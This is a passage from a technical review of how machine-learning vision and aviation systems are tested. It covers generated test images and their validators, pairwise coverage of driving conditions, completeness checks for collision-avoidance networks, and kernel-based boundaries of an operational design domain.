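where σ is the classifier's confidence in a class. A negative value means that the classifier prefers a wrong class, and the search stops. Otherwise the ten vectors with the lowest fitness survive, and the procedure mixes and alters them to replace the rest, for up to 250 rounds. It also keeps every number in a vector within the range observed beforehand.

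The researchers tried 100 seeds per model and task, with a small and a large step size, and recruited 364 people to judge the images. They did not use automatic validators, because these ignore labels. With the large step, the number of images that fooled the classifier, were valid and kept their label was as follows:

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
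| House numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The diffusion model performed best on complex photographs and worst on digits. Although its text prompt names the class, only 56% of its valid teddy bear images still looked like teddy bears to the assessors. It takes about two seconds to generate an ImageNet picture, compared with about 0.02 seconds for the GAN, which matters in a search that generates thousands of images.

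Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across the models that larger steps harm validity or labels. The diffusion model's house numbers are an exception, where small steps produced 15 usable images and large steps produced four. No model produced more than 15 usable house-number images from 100 seeds.

A tester can also pull latent vectors toward their average, a technique called truncation:

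w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w is the original vector, w̄ is the average vector, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. Lower values of ψ make the image more ordinary. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested truncation with a GAN. Without truncation, people accepted 11 of 25 handwritten digits. At ψ = 0.6, they accepted 20, but a measure of visual diversity among the accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. At ψ = 0.5, both numbers were lower than at ψ = 0.6.

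The samples are very small, but the trade-off is plausible because truncation moves a test set toward typical cases, which are easier to recognise and less varied. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ only as far as each seed required. People then accepted 15 of 25, and the measured variety rose to 0.252.

### Newer validators

SelfOracle is still in use. *XMutant* (2025), which presents another test generator, uses it and cites its high agreement with people in a large comparative study, but also uses human assessors. The assessors are a sensible precaution, since a tool can have high average agreement with people and still accept most of the bad images.

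*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single VAE score with 13 measures of how an altered image differs from its original, such as changes in texture, edges and the features a neural network extracts. A small classifier learns from these measures which alterations are acceptable. If the classifier isn't confident about an image, a person can judge it, and the classifier then retrains with that answer.

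The researchers tested it on 847 photographs of equipment on utility poles in South Korea. A company that looks for defects in power grids had used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow, each at light, moderate and heavy levels, which gave 7,623 new images. Two trained labellers rejected distorted or implausible images, and experts then checked that any defect, such as a cracked insulator, was still there and that no new one had appeared. After the researchers removed the images on which the labellers disagreed, only 54.2% of the rest were valid.

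Without further human review, the 13 measures were on average 15% more accurate than a VAE threshold that used the same number of human labels. With human review, the method reached 96% accuracy on the power-grid images when people labelled 19.5% of them. Human answers count as correct in that figure, so the classifier itself was right on about 95% of the rest. People had to label 48.8% of the small photographs of cars and other objects to reach the same overall accuracy.

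Other recent work also shows the limits of a single score. *TestifAI* (2026) uses the Kernel Inception Distance, which compares the features of altered and unaltered images, as a stand-in for validity. In its examples, recognisable and unrecognisable images can have the same distance. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) uses a jury of three AI models that can interpret images. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.37 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. One of them, Gemini, accepted 99.4% of the real images but only 43.8% of the altered ones. No people judged the images, so the study cannot show whether Gemini was too strict or the others too lenient.

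Realism isn't quite the same as validity either. Riccio and Tonella note that people may still recognise the dog in an altered photograph that looks extremely unrealistic. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) is stricter, arguing that a cartoon-like picture may be recognisable but arguably not a valid test. It therefore asks people separately whether the label still applies, how real the image looks and whether they are unsure. *VLTest* (2026), a tool for testing models that answer questions about images, tries to prevent label errors. Before running the model under test, it removes variants that are likely to change the correct answer.

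### Familiar, recognisable or inside the ODD

The validators test whether a generated image resembles the training data, and Riccio and Tonella's assessors judged whether it was recognisable to people. Lying inside the ODD is a separate property, which nobody in these studies of digits and house numbers tested because the datasets don't come with an ODD.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) separates the ODD from the region that a model has learned. Its example is a traffic-sign detector in a car developed for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare sign that appears in only a few training images may be inside the ODD but outside the learned region. The learned region can also have gaps, for example if the developers tuned the training for the best overall score and the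 model failed to learn one sign.

Hodge and colleagues use out-of-distribution detection, the general name for methods like the VAE check, to detect when a system leaves its ODD. Their own example shows why this isn't enough by itself. A detector that compares images with the training data might raise an alarm at the rare but permitted sign and might accept a Chinese sign that looks much like a European one.

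The three properties can occur in several combinations:

| Image and system | Resembles the training data | People recognise it | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare European sign, European car | No | Yes | Yes |
| Motorway picture, city-street detector trained partly on motorways by accident | Yes | Yes | No |
| Black-and-white outline of a 5, system that reads colour photographs of houses | No | Yes | No |
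| Patchwork of realistic fragments, pizza classifier | Yes | No | No |
| Utility pole hidden by blowing snow, inspection system for Canadian winters | Uncertain | No | Yes, if the ODD includes heavy snow |

The snow-covered pole is the most awkward case. Ghobari and colleagues treat such an image as invalid because even an expert couldn't find a defect in it. That is reasonable when the test measures how many defects the system finds. But if the ODD includes heavy snow, the system will encounter such views in use, and a tester who deletes all these images won't learn whether the system reports that it can't inspect the pole or declares it undamaged. The images belong in a separate test where the correct answer is that no inspection is possible.

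A tester can use the conditions that a simulator records for each image to check whether the scene is inside the ODD, and relevance rules can then exclude scenes that are outside it. Diffusion models can produce driving scenes with requested conditions, but someone still has to check that the images show those conditions. A tester cannot read the weather or time of day from a latent vector unless someone has worked out which directions in the latent space correspond to them.

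## Driving and flight: the domain as a table of conditions

A tester can write the domain as a table in which each cell is a combination of conditions, remove the combinations that cannot occur, and find or generate an image for each one that remains. Because she chooses the conditions before she has the image, she doesn't have to infer them from a latent vector.

Such tables grow quickly. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, each needing at least one image. Software testers had the same problem with programs that have many settings. They used combinatorial testing, which covers every small group of conditions instead of every full combination. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), by Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch, applied this method to the images used to train and test driving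 systems.

### The arithmetic of pairs

Pairwise testing, the most common form of combinatorial testing, requires every combination of values for any two attributes to appear in at least one test. Ten attributes with four values each form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations in total. One image has a value for all ten attributes, so it covers 45 combinations, one for each pair. The tester therefore needs at least 720 / 45 = 16 images.

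Sixteen tests would be enough only if no value pair appeared twice, so no two tests could agree on two attributes. Each value of an attribute would then appear in exactly four tests, which form six pairs, so 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of tests would agree on that attribute. Sixteen tests form 120 pairs, which is enough for at most five attributes. A set for ten attributes has to be somewhat larger, perhaps 30 tests, but that is still far fewer than a million.

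Suppose the pedestrian detector fails only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the pedestrian wears a dark coat. A pairwise set includes every pair of these conditions, but the pairs may appear in three different images, and the detector may pass on all three. The table has 120 groups of three attributes with 64 combinations each, or 7,680 triples. Thirty tests cover at most 30 × 120 = 3,600 triples, so they miss more than half. Covering all triples would take at least 64 tests, which could still miss a failure that needs four conditions.

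The method assumes, as *TestifAI* states, that most failures involve only a few factors. Gladisch and colleagues cite case studies of spacecraft and medical software in which many errors came from one input or two together. It is less clear that this holds for neural networks. A conventional program may contain a line of code that fails when two particular settings coincide, whereas a network mixes the effects of all the conditions in an image from its first layers onward.

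The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the conditions into attributes, a point *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes about tests that alter both pictures and text. Suppose the conditions are rain, fog and snow, each light, moderate or heavy, at four times of day. If the tester treats the nine combinations of weather type and intensity as values of one attribute, pairwise coverage requires each of them at each time of day, which takes 36 tests. If she treats type and intensity as separate attributes, 12 tests are enough. Both sets have 100% pairwise coverage, but the set of 12 may omit heavy fog at night, even though it includes fog at night and heavy weather at night.

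### From a table to test images

Gladisch and colleagues worked through an example from the Euro NCAP safety tests for cars, in which a child crosses the road in front of an approaching car at an intersection with traffic lights. A domain expert described the scene with ten attributes. Seven describe its appearance: time of day, fog, street condition, sky, rain, reflections on the road, and shadows on the road. The other three describe the person, who can be an adult or a child, can walk, jog or cycle, and can stand out from the background or blend into it.

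These attributes give 11,520 combinations. For illustration, the team added one constraint, that a wet or icy street always has reflections. This removes half of the combinations with wet or icy streets, a fifth of the total, and leaves 9,216. PICT, an open-source program, covered all 321 remaining pairs of values with 21 tests. That is almost the minimum, because pairing five street conditions with four times of day takes 20 tests. Covering all triples of values took 73 tests, and covering all combinations of values for every group of eight attributes took 4,393, nearly half of those remaining.

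Each of these tests is a row of values, such as a dry street by day under a cloudy sky with a child on foot. Someone has to turn the row into an image, either with a simulator or by sending out a crew to find and record such a scene. The team had already simulated eight scenarios, which covered 54.5% of the value pairs. Starting from these eight, PICT added 15 tests to cover the missing pairs.

Gladisch and colleagues compared this with random collection by drawing rows at random from the table, with every value equally likely. On average, 21 random rows missed about 28 of the 321 pairs, and 50 rows missed about three. With 100 rows, usually none were missing. Random collection did fairly well only because the draw was so even. Some values are rare on real roads, so a car that records whatever conditions it drives through would need far more than 100 images to capture an icy street in fog.

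Tables used in practice are much larger than the NCAP example. The team's description of roads and lanes has 15 attributes and about 1.8 trillion combinations, yet 420 tests cover all 6,604 value pairs. When the team added road friction with four values, the number of combinations quadrupled, but a new pairwise set still had 420 tests. A developer who wanted to keep the old tests, all of which had normal friction, would need to add only 63. This makes the method practical for projects in which engineers discover new hazards as they go.

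### Measuring a dataset that already exists

The same program can show which value pairs an existing dataset lacks. Public collections of street scenes were the obvious datasets to check, but they had no detailed records of weather, light or road surface, so Gladisch and colleagues used the labels that mark which object each pixel belongs to. They treated each type of object as an attribute with two values, present or absent, and counted a type as present if it filled at least 50 pixels.

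Cityscapes, a widely used collection, has 34 such labels. They form 561 pairs with four combinations of values each, or 2,244 value pairs in total, and 13 well-chosen images could cover them all. The 2,307 training pictures in the analysis covered 89.8% of the value pairs, and the 464 validation pictures, none of which had a tunnel, covered 82.9%. Coverage was 96.4% in A2D2, a larger dataset from Audi with 10,557 pictures and 38 labels.

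The gaps in the Cityscapes training set were less serious than the coverage figure suggests. Three labels had the same value in every picture: part of the recording car and a border area outside the region of interest were always present, and no region was ever labelled as a licence plate. These three labels must account for at least 195 of the roughly 229 missing value pairs, and coverage among the other 31 labels was about 98%. A photograph without the recording car would raise the score but wouldn't represent a new driving condition. The missing licence plates are probably a gap in the labelling, since the streets were full of cars.

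The experiment showed that the calculation works for large datasets. It provided no evidence about fog, darkness or wet roads, because the labels didn't include them.

### Combining alterations of one image

A year later, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues in Texas and at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used pairwise sets to generate images directly. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, they took 19 frames from a driving video and combined seven alterations, including blur, brightness and rotation, each with up to ten settings. They tested three networks that predict a steering angle. Of 121 altered versions of one frame, 29 changed one network's predicted angle by more than 2.5 degrees, and 95 changed another's by more than that amount.

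They first discarded any single alteration that by itself changed a network's steering angle by more than 2.5 degrees, because it might be invalid. The choice of valid images therefore depended on the networks being tested. If a slight rotation really does cause a steering error that large, the test leaves that rotation out.

The results also don't show whether pairs of alterations cause the failures. Each test combines several alterations, so seven shifts of two degrees could add up to a large error without any two of them interacting. Chandrasekaran and colleagues hypothesize that a few factors are enough and describe their results as initial support.

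They also reported that the tests activated more neurons. *M$^3$-Test* cites later work in which higher neuron coverage was not associated with better defect detection. It therefore evaluates tests by the failures they expose as well as the combinations they cover.

### Collision avoidance in the air

In August 2026, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center proposed a procedure for measuring the completeness and representativeness that EASA requires, and tried it on two neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. One advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the other to turn. The test data are simulated encounters between two aircraft, recorded as 1.97 million rows of numbers. They include no images, so the study shows how to measure a table of conditions but not how to connect it to images.

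The procedure is a loop:

1. Check whether each parameter follows its intended distribution, which is representativeness in the proportional sense.
2. If it doesn't, add data and check again.
3. Once every parameter passes, check completeness, meaning whether the data include the required combinations.
4. If combinations are missing, add data for them and return to the start.

Representativeness comes first because data added to correct a distribution also change which combinations are present. But data added to fill empty combinations change the distributions in turn, so a developer may have to repeat both steps.

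The intended distribution should come from real flights if possible, then from reference simulations, then from physical reasoning, and finally from experts. In the trial, it came from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. The team divided each parameter's range into bins, usually 100, and required every bin to contain at least one row. They then compared the intended distribution P with the observed distribution Q in two ways:

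D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ) and V = √( χ² / n )

The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is especially sensitive to bins that should contain data but don't. The second, Cramér's V, starts from χ², the usual statistic for comparing observed and expected counts, and divides it by the number of rows n. An ordinary χ² test was useless here because, with so many rows, even trivial differences come out as significant. On the team's own scale, a KL divergence of 0.5 or more or a V of 0.4 or more is a fail.

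| Parameter | Intended distribution | Bins with data | KL divergence | V as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | Normal | 90% | 1.038 | 0.168 |
| Own vertical speed | Normal | 64% | 1.551 | 0.236 |
| Time to closest approach (climb/descend network) | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Distance to other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Bearing | Uniform | 99% | 1.116 | 0.278 |
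| Relative heading | Uniform | 95% | 1.160 | 0.556 |
| Other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| Time to closest approach (turn network) | Uniform | 100% | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Four of the eight parameters pass and four fail, so under the procedure's own rules neither dataset would reach the completeness check. This isn't surprising, because the data came from earlier experiments with a different purpose. Relative altitude shows why coverage alone isn't enough. The rows cover 90% of the bins, but most of them lie within 500 feet of zero, while the intended distribution extends 2,800 feet in each direction. The intended distribution may be partly at fault, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge, because realistic encounters concentrate near small differences in altitude.

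The published values of V don't seem to match the formula. For the time to closest approach in the climb/descend network, V is 0.0013, which with at most 1.97 million rows implies a χ² of about 3. With 100 bins, a χ² test at the 5% level rejects only above about 123, yet Stefani and colleagues report that it rejected this parameter. The figures would fit if their software also divided V by its largest possible value, √99, or about 10. Without that division, V for relative altitude would be about 1.7, which clearly fails, although they rate it "good". The two measures would then agree on all four failures.

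### Filling the combinations

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) worked out the completeness step in a companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They divided five parameters of the climb/descend system, with slightly different ranges, into bins, giving 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. They then reduced the last advice given to the pilot and the other aircraft's vertical speed to one bin each, which left 192,000 combinations.

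Physics then ruled out more. Two aircraft can't collide if they are too far apart in altitude to meet in the time that remains. If only one of them climbs or descends, at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, the largest relevant difference in altitude is

h_max(τ) = min( 1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ )

where τ is the time to closest approach and 100 feet is the threshold for a near collision. The whole altitude range becomes relevant from about 26 seconds. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. In the end, 76,416 cells remained, and the data covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. The program lists the empty cells, and a developer can translate each into a new simulated encounter.

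The companion paper requires coverage of every combination of values, whereas EASA anticipates pairwise coverage in its guidance, according to the August paper. Before any constraints, the three remaining parameters have 100 × 32 + 100 × 60 + 32 × 60 = 11,120 value pairs, compared with 192,000 combinations of all three. Covering every combination is feasible because there are only three parameters and a simulator can produce encounters easily.

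Stefani and colleagues describe the reduction as conservative because it discards no safety-relevant combination, but this is true only under their assumptions. The altitude bound depends on the other aircraft flying level, and they note that it must be wider if both aircraft can climb. Removing diverging encounters is harder to defend. A faulty network could create a conflict by advising a climb when the pilot is safely descending away from another aircraft, and the table no longer contains the states in which it would give that advice.

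### Who chooses the attributes and edges

People decide which attributes to include, so a full table can still lack a condition that nobody thought of. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) compares existing driving datasets with the needs of city trucks and trams. Most of the datasets come from passenger cars, and low bridges, underpasses and overhanging branches are largely absent from them. A table designed for a car might not have an attribute for bridge height.

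The edges of the bins matter as much. If the developers of the flight system halved the width of every bin, the 192,000 cells would become 1,536,000 and coverage would probably fall, even with the same data and network. With one bin per parameter, coverage would be 100%. Stefani and colleagues want narrow bins where a parameter most affects safety, but in their trial they assumed equal importance throughout.

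Some limits are easy to express in terms of the image. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a railway application in which experts permitted rotations between −30° and +30° and shifts of up to 5 millimetres. Weather is harder to express this way. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) gives the example of a landing system that must work from −5 °C to 40 °C, in mist or in sunshine. A camera doesn't record temperature, so engineers have to translate the weather into properties such as contrast and brightness, and justify the translation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that limits stated for the whole system don't always match the limits that matter to the network. For example, mist and a dirty lens can both lower contrast.

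### How an image gets its row in the table

A simulator can record the conditions of each image it produces, but a photograph needs labels from another source. Kroth and colleagues found that datasets usually label vehicles and people well but rarely record the exact weather. Temporary changes such as roadworks seldom have labels either. If the dataset gives the place and time of a recording, a tester can look up the road in OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain, and the weather in Open-Meteo. Both can be wrong about a particular picture, because the map may be out of date and the weather figures come from an atmospheric model, not from the car.

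AI models that interpret images are another option. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four of them on 232 conditions and road features, with ten images each. Their best method used separate prompts for signs, markings, scenery, weather and other hazards, and supplied definitions with step-by-step instructions. Each image was labelled only with its most prominent feature, so this test measured how often a model found that feature but not how often it reported something that wasn't there. The team used a second dataset to measure these false reports.

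For coverage, a false label is more dangerous than a missed one. Suppose a tester has 1,000 night images, none with fog, and the model wrongly labels 1% of them as foggy. She can expect about ten images in the cell for foggy nights, and one is enough to mark it as covered. A missed label only sends her to look for an image she already has.

### One image per cell

Stefani and colleagues stress that a covered cell shows only that someone tested the system there, not that it behaves correctly. If the detector passes all n images drawn at random from a cell, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in that cell is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After one image, the limit is 95%. It takes 59 images to bring it down to 5%, and 299 to reach 1%.

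The pedestrian detector has eight cells, so 299 images for each would mean 2,392 images. The flight system has 76,416 cells, so even 59 encounters per cell would come to about 4.5 million. The calculation also assumes that samples are drawn at random from everything the cell contains, which would not be true of images of a single simulated street.

Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, links each scenario in an ODD to the data that show it. A scenario combines the vehicle's own possible movements, those of other road users or aircraft, and the surroundings. A developer can then check whether every scenario has data, whether each has a minimum number of data points, and whether the data are spread without bias. Because the links work in both directions, the developer can find both scenarios without data, which should be recorded next, and images without a scenario,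 which are candidates for removal from the training data.

Kroth and colleagues propose a similar loop for recording drives, in which a team compares the ODD it defined with the conditions it captured and plans the next drive to fill the gaps. The team can choose the streets in advance, and to some extent the weather, but it has to wait for roadworks and unusual traffic to occur. Rabe has not yet tested his method on established datasets or measured whether networks trained on the reduced data perform as well. Those datasets include Cityscapes, which lacked the detailed condition records that Gladisch and colleagues needed in 2020.

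## Aviation: the domain inferred from recorded data

A developer who writes an ODD as a table has to know how its parameters limit one another. An aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility, and a car's tightest turn depends on its speed. With twenty parameters, an expert would have to decide for each of 190 pairs whether one value restricts the other, and then consider groups of three or more. Some relations follow from physics, like the altitude limit for aircraft on a collision course. Stefani and colleagues recommend that engineers use data to estimate the relations that have no formula.

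Christensen and colleagues, also at the German Aerospace Center, infer the whole ODD from data. They collect data on the conditions in which a system has run, and a program draws a boundary around those conditions.

### Boxes and hulls

The simplest boundary is a box that runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each parameter. A box around the altitudes and speeds of an airliner's ordinary flights includes the combination of landing speed and cruising altitude, at which the airliner would stall. A convex hull fits more tightly. In two dimensions it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the recorded points, so it can exclude an empty corner of the box but not a dent or a hole in the data.

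In one of Christensen and colleagues' test cases, the true domain consists of two disks of radius 1.5 whose centres are about 7.1 units apart. The disks fill 22% of the smallest box around them and half of their convex hull. The rest of the hull lies between the disks and contains no permitted conditions. A tester who used the hull as the domain would count failures in that region against the system, although nobody designed it to work there.

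### Sorting data by its place in the domain

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) supply names that engineers also need, for data on either side of a boundary and for data that end up on the wrong side by mistake. They characterise an ODD by the kinds of data a system may encounter, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually start from scenarios.

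The example is a component that uses machine learning during take-off. Its ODD covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 (0.4 times the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train a model, so the model inside the component has a smaller ODD that starts at 0 feet. The examples below refer to the model.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Use |
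|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | Training, and testing whether the model generalises |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | Testing the boundary and designing monitors for extreme values |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, inside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | Testing extreme values in combination |
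| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, outside the ODD | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where no runway exists | Removing impossible combinations |
| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft | Designing input filters, and checking whether the ODD is too narrow |
| Inlier | Data that an error has moved into the ODD | The same outlier, with its altitude wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft | Justifying a cross-check against independent inputs |
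| Novelty | Data that would lie outside if the ODD listed another parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in warmer air than in the training data | Finding missing parameters |

An operating point's category depends on whether the engineer is considering the model's ODD or the component's. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the component, which must also handle lower altitudes. If an aircraft takes off from below sea level, the component has to detect that its model can't be used and switch to another function.

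Novelties are especially hard to catch in operation because engineers would already have listed the missing parameter if they had known to monitor it. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want engineers to look for missing parameters during development. Their scheme comes from an industry committee that is writing certification guidance, and they rely on the committee's consensus to validate it. The scheme also requires an existing boundary, because engineers can't identify outliers without one.

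### A kernel around every recorded state

Christensen and colleagues build the boundary in six steps:

1. They separate records that they know to be inside the ODD from any that they know to be outside, and set some of the inside records aside at random.
2. They merge the remaining inside records that differ by less than the recording equipment can resolve. Otherwise, a state that the equipment logged many times would distort the boundary.
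3. Each remaining inside record becomes an anchor and receives a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls toward 0 with distance.
4. The program combines the kernels into a single affinity between 0 and 1.
5. It shrinks kernels until every known outside point has a sufficiently low affinity.
6. It uses the records from step 1 to set a threshold. Any condition whose affinity reaches the threshold counts as inside the ODD.

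For a condition x, the kernel of anchor i and the combined affinity are

αᵢ(x) = exp( −½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ² ) and α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

where k runs over the parameters and σᵢₖ is the width of the kernel along parameter k. The widths come from the data. Apart from a tiny minimum, the default rule is

σᵢₖ² = ln N × d² × exp( −dᵢₖ / d )

where N is the number of anchors, d the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and dᵢₖ the distance from anchor i to its own nearest neighbour along parameter k. An isolated record gets a narrow kernel, so one stray reading adds little to the domain.

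Suppose there is one parameter, with anchors at 0 and 2, and both kernels have a width of 1 (the default rule gives 1.01). At x = 1, each kernel has the value exp(−½) ≈ 0.61, so the affinity is 1 − 0.39² ≈ 0.85. At x = 4, the kernels have the values 0.0003 and 0.135, so the affinity is about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the program admits 1 and rejects 4.

The recorded data contain no observation at 1. The program admits that point because it is close to two observed ones, on the assumption that conditions near observed ones are also permitted. For the same reason, it admits everything from about −1.18 to 3.18, a wider range than the convex hull of the observations, which runs from 0 to 2.

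Suppose the developer knows that 1 is outside the ODD and tolerates an affinity of at most 0.1 there. The program finds the kernel with the largest value at that point, multiplies its squared width by a fixed factor, say 0.5, and checks the affinity again. After six steps, three for each kernel, the affinity at 1 has fallen to 0.04. At the same threshold, the program now admits only the intervals from −0.42 to 0.42 and from 1.58 to 2.42. This excludes 1, but it also excludes 3, although the developer had said nothing about 3.

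As with SelfOracle, the developer sets the threshold by choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate. If she accepts 10% and has 999 held-out records, she ranks them by affinity and uses the 100th lowest value. A new record from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold. The calculation gives no upper limit on how many invalid conditions the program admits.

### Tests on known shapes

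Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial domains with known boundaries. They drew 1,000 anchors from each domain and 100,000 test points from a larger box around it. They compared the method with one-class classifiers, which also learn a region from examples inside it.

The F-measure combines precision, the share of admitted points that are inside the domain, and recall, the share of points inside the domain that the program admits. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve over all thresholds, which is 1 if every point inside the domain has a higher affinity than every point outside it.

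| True domain | Kernel method | Best one-class classifier | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with a corner cut off | 0.992 | 0.998 (Gaussian mixture) | 0.988 |
| Ring | 0.990 | 0.998 (Gaussian mixture) | 0.901 |
| Two disks | 0.985 | 0.997 (Gaussian mixture, one-class support vector machine) | 0.482 |
| Banana | 0.970 | 0.986 (kernel density estimate) | 0.332 |
| Five-dimensional shape | 0.856 | 0.882 (Gaussian mixture) | 0.632 |

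The kernel method beats the convex hull on every shape, by a wide margin on the disks and the banana, but some other classifier always does slightly better. Christensen and colleagues argue that a certifier needs a boundary that doesn't depend on the order of the records and that reliably excludes known outside points; they don't claim superior accuracy. A classifier based on the distance to the nearest recorded points also has the first property, and developers could set a threshold from held-out records for any of these classifiers. The explicit exclusion step is a better reason to choose kernels. In each of 72 test settings, it brought the known outside points below the limit, although one run took 32,551 steps. It excluded at most 5% of the valid test points that the program had previously admitted.

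A fixed threshold of 0.5 works on the two-dimensional shapes but fails in five dimensions, where it admits 86% of the outside points because many small kernel values add up. Thresholds set from held-out records work much better. In tests on the cut square, the ring and the five-dimensional shape, they excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points, and the rate of wrongly excluded inside points was close to the chosen rate.

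The method also has some trouble with the dependencies between parameters that motivated it, because its kernels can stretch along each parameter separately but can't tilt to follow two that rise together. To measure this, the team used a narrow band as the true domain and compared it with the region that the program admitted. With 1,000 anchors, the overlap was 92% of the total area the two covered for a horizontal band, but only 74% for a steep one. More anchors improve the fit in both cases.

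### The collision-avoidance case

The aviation test used data from the two collision-avoidance networks that Stefani and colleagues studied. Merging left 622,110 anchors for the climb/descend network and 385,925 for the turn network. Christensen and colleagues checked the resulting domains against the parameter ranges from earlier research, using a million test points for each network.

Precision was above 99% at every threshold. For the climb/descend network, recall was 63.3% at the most lenient threshold and 59.2% at the threshold that excludes 10% of valid records. For the turn network, recall fell from 65.5% to 46.1% between the same two thresholds. Christensen and colleagues explain that the recorded data contain no states from large parts of the known ODD.

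The recall for the climb/descend network probably overstates how much of the ODD the program recovered. Half of the test points were recorded states that the team had shifted slightly, and half were drawn uniformly from the known ranges, enlarged by 10%. If that means 10% at both ends of each of the three continuous ranges, then (1/1.2)³ = 58% of the uniform points lie inside the ODD. Counting the shifted states as inside too, as nearly all of them should be, puts 78.9% of all test points inside, exactly the share that Christensen and colleagues report. The shifted states then make up 63.3% of the inside points, which equals the recall. The program therefore seems to have accepted nearly all the shifted states and almost none of the uniform points.

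The high precision isn't surprising either. The known ODD is a box, with no relations among its parameters, and the recorded states lie inside it, so any boundary that follows those states closely would have high precision. Comparison with a box also can't show whether the method recovers dependencies between parameters.

A separate experiment provides better evidence. The team declared part of the climb/descend domain off-limits, where the altitude difference was at most 300 feet and at most eight seconds remained before the closest approach. The convex hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of new points from that region. The kernel method admitted 4.2% without any examples of what to exclude, and 0.55% once the region's 62,192 records served as known outside points. A developer who has no such records for a dangerous condition can't count on this step to exclude it.

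### Where a system has been and where it is meant to work

Someone still has to decide which recorded states belong in the ODD. Two aircraft at nearly the same altitude, eight seconds before they meet, are in the kind of danger that a collision-avoidance system exists to prevent. Its designers might include that situation in the ODD, or they might exclude it because advice would come too late. A tenth of the recorded states came from this region, but the designers can't use that proportion to decide whether to include it.

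Recordings can extend far beyond the intended domain. For the climb/descend network, Stefani and colleagues specified a time to closest approach of 0 to 40 seconds, but the values in their simulation data span about 150 seconds. Some are negative because they were recorded after the aircraft had passed each other. A developer who labelled every row as inside the domain would get an ODD that includes these out-of-range values.

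Recordings can also cover too narrow a range of conditions. The other aircraft always flew level in these simulations, so Christensen and colleagues left its vertical speed out of the kernels. A program that checks only the remaining parameters would treat a climbing aircraft the same as a level one, even though the recordings include no encounters with a climbing aircraft.

Kaakai and colleagues describe a similar conflict in their take-off example. The specified limit is Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed it during take-off. If the recordings include those flights, a boundary drawn from them will extend toward Mach 0.5. Either the developers never meant the component for cargo aircraft, or they forgot a requirement. People who know the component's purpose have to decide which, because the data can only reveal the conflict.

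Recordings from service are therefore better evidence about the TOD, the conditions of actual use, than about the ODD. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary includes unsafe conditions that were recorded and excludes valid ones that weren't. They present the result as evidence to use alongside expert knowledge. They haven't tested the method on mislabelled records or on operating conditions that change after development.

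### From flight states to images

The kernels apply to a row of numbers, so a tester can check a generated image only if she knows the values it was generated from. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* gives limits on these values for a camera system that finds the runway during landing. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point on the runway, approach at an angle of 2.2° to 3.8°, and stay within 4° of the centreline. There are also limits on its pitch, roll and yaw. The tester also needs the camera's focal length to work out where the runway should appear in the image.

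An image that a generative model produces from a text prompt comes with no recorded aircraft position, so the tester would have to estimate one from the outline of the runway.

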